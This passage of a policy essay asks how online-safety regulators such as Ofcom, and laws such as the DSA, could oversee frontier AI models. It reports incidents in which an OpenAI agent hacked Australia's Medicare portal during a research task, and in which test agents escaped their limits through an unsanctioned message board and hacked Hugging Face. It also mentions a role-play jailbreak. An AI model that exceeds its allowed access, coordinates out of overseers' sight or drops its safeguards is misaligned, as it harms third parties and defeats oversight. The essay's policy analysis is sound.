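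A tester who sends a chatbot 300 separate prompts about self-harm will learn little about how it responds to a lonely person who has talked to it for 300 hours. The company's logs would be more useful, but they are among the most private records it holds. Even a very low failure rate would leave many people at risk. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations a week involving suicidal thoughts or intent.

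Online-safety law could do more to oversee frontier models if lawmakers changed it. Fraser and colleagues sort the existing rules into those that block content or users, those that address unhealthy relationships, and those that make companies account for their decisions. They think Australia's code is strong on blocking and accountability but should do more about unhealthy relationships. OpenAI's voluntary measures lead the world on relationship risks but offer little accountability or transparency. A regulator could reasonably require companies both to address relationship risks and to be transparent and accountable for their decisions.

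A chatbot that helps with a cyberattack meets the first premise, because the help arrives as text or code. Burnham told MPs that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the OSA's list of priority offences includes fraud and does not appear to include hacking, so a provider might have a clear duty when its chatbot writes a scam email and a much weaker one when the same chatbot writes a program that steals the victim's password.

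The DSA is somewhat better suited to this case, because the systemic risks it covers include harm to public security and ChatGPT is now a designated service. The Commission could ask OpenAI how it assessed the risk that ChatGPT helps hackers. But the Commission would still have to argue that ordinary chat is part of the search service, and attackers may prefer a coding tool or a programming interface to the app. The best protection is for the developer to detect and ban attackers within minutes. A regulator can't act that quickly, but it can check in advance that the developer can do this.

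### The Medicare portal breach

In the fourth case, an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task in June 2026, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent hacked into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data about the country's public health insurance, and accessed both public and non-public files. The public learned of this only in late September. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

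The harm here was an action on somebody else's computer. Takedown systems, age checks and filters for illegal pictures would have made no difference. Unauthorised access is a crime when a person does it knowingly, but it is hard to say whose knowledge counts when an agent does it during a research task. OpenAI could change the agent, so the third premise holds. The fourth fails because a regulator can't demand the logs of an incident that nobody has told it about.

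A duty to report incidents would have been the most useful rule. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists its absence among the UK's ten gaps, and Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly. A broader duty of care could also help. In November, Australia's Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on a bill that would create a digital duty of care, in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill includes risk assessments and protection from seriously harmful material and conduct.

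Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a member of that committee and a former AI start-up founder, had earlier called for the proposed duty to apply to AI companies. Dundas Lawyers' *AI businesses should have duty of care* describes it as a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm from the use of their platforms. A generous reading of this duty might include harm that an agent does to outsiders. But a regulator whose job is to protect people online would then have to judge whether the agent's network access was suitably limited, which is a question for a security engineer.

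### A model that never leaves the developer

A model used only inside the company that developed it has no public users, so the OSA and the DSA have no service to regulate. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

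Developers also increasingly use their models to build the next ones. AISI told Burnham there was evidence that this was speeding up development, although it was highly uncertain how far the process would go. A serious mistake in that work might affect every later product. The developer is the only company able to fix it and, without a law on internal use, the only one likely to know about it. Online-safety enforcement can do almost nothing about this, and widening its definition of a service would not help. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore treats controls on internal deployment, training and containment as a separate gap.

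### Lending methods to a model regulator

Online-safety law may still be useful to a regulator of frontier models, even if it can't replace one. Its drafting is the easiest part to borrow. A frontier law could adapt Ofcom's powers over information, tests and outside experts to fill the gap in access to models, and add a power to hold back a release.

Some methods would transfer almost unchanged, because a regulator testing for cyber risks needs the same basic precautions as one testing for fake nudes. Ofcom also has experience handling many cases at once. By January 2026, less than a year after the OSA's first safety duties took effect, it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms, including Joi.com, another generative AI service, and X, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

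Staff are harder to share. Ofcom's lawyers and investigators know how to write a precise demand for evidence and give a company a fair chance to respond, and a new regulator would need both skills quickly. Most of Ofcom's online-safety specialists could do little to help assess a test of a model's biological weapons risks. A joint team would make sense for a particular investigation, with AISI designing the technical tests and Ofcom handling the legal process. But moving many people permanently would weaken Ofcom, whose supporters already think it is too cautious.

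### Dividing the work

A more ambitious proposal is to let online-safety regulators deal with consumer harms while model-level law covers the rest. According to Just Security, AI governance is already splitting into fast enforcement against familiar harms and slower work on long-term, systemic risks. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, approves of the UK's decision to bring chatbots into the existing system of online regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also recommends a mixture, suggesting that the UK may need targeted rules for known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

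The five cases support this division fairly well. Grok's images and the companion chatbot suit a regulator that understands platforms, children and victims. The Medicare breach and the internal model need one that understands agents, computer security and the developer's own research. The cyberattack partly fits each, because the chatbot's filters and account bans are features of a service and the hacking skill is a capability of the model.

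Dividing the work by type of harm would lead two regulators to investigate the same fault when it causes harms in both their areas, and each might order a different repair. For example, a chatbot might drop its safeguards when a user asks it to act out a scene from a play, and the same trick might work for fake nudes, suicide methods and malware. A cleaner rule would make the online-safety regulator responsible for the finished service, including its age checks, reporting tools and filters, and the model regulator responsible for the model's capabilities, security and internal use. Agents that can act on outside systems should go to the model regulator first, because their worst harms may never involve a platform.

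Someone would also have to settle disputes between the two. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many UK regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator to protect human rights. One new body probably could not handle both discrimination by ordinary software and the dangers of frontier models, because they require very different expertise. But it could at least decide which regulator leads a case.

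### Duplicate duties and diverted effort

When regulators share oversight, companies risk having to do the same work twice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* complains that state laws, online-safety systems and international enforcement are tackling the same harms in isolation, and calls for common standards across borders. A developer might have to report one red-team test in several formats, each with its own definition of systemic risk. EU law tries to prevent this by presuming that a model inside a very large service has met some of the AI Act's duties. That reduces paperwork, but each regulator could assume that the other has checked.

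Some duplication is justified, because tests with the filters measure something different from tests without them. Repeating the same test is wasteful, so the two regulators should accept one set of results where their requirements overlap and publish a list of what else each needs.

Diverted effort is harder to detect. Ministers could announce that they had closed the chatbot loophole and then feel less pressure to pass a law on frontier models, even though closing it would not address agents or internal use. Parliament's debates in autumn 2026 are some evidence against this, because the Grok scandal did not stop MPs from demanding broader powers. Recent incidents involving agents probably did more to keep the subject under discussion than any online-safety case.

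Conversely, a new AI law could distract from enforcing the existing one. Woods warned the Lords committee that bringing in something entirely new would discourage services from complying with the current rules and cause another long delay. She was talking about replacing the OSA, but a developer expecting a new frontier law might also be less inclined to comply with the current one. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping the existing duties in force until the new regulator was ready to take over any of them.
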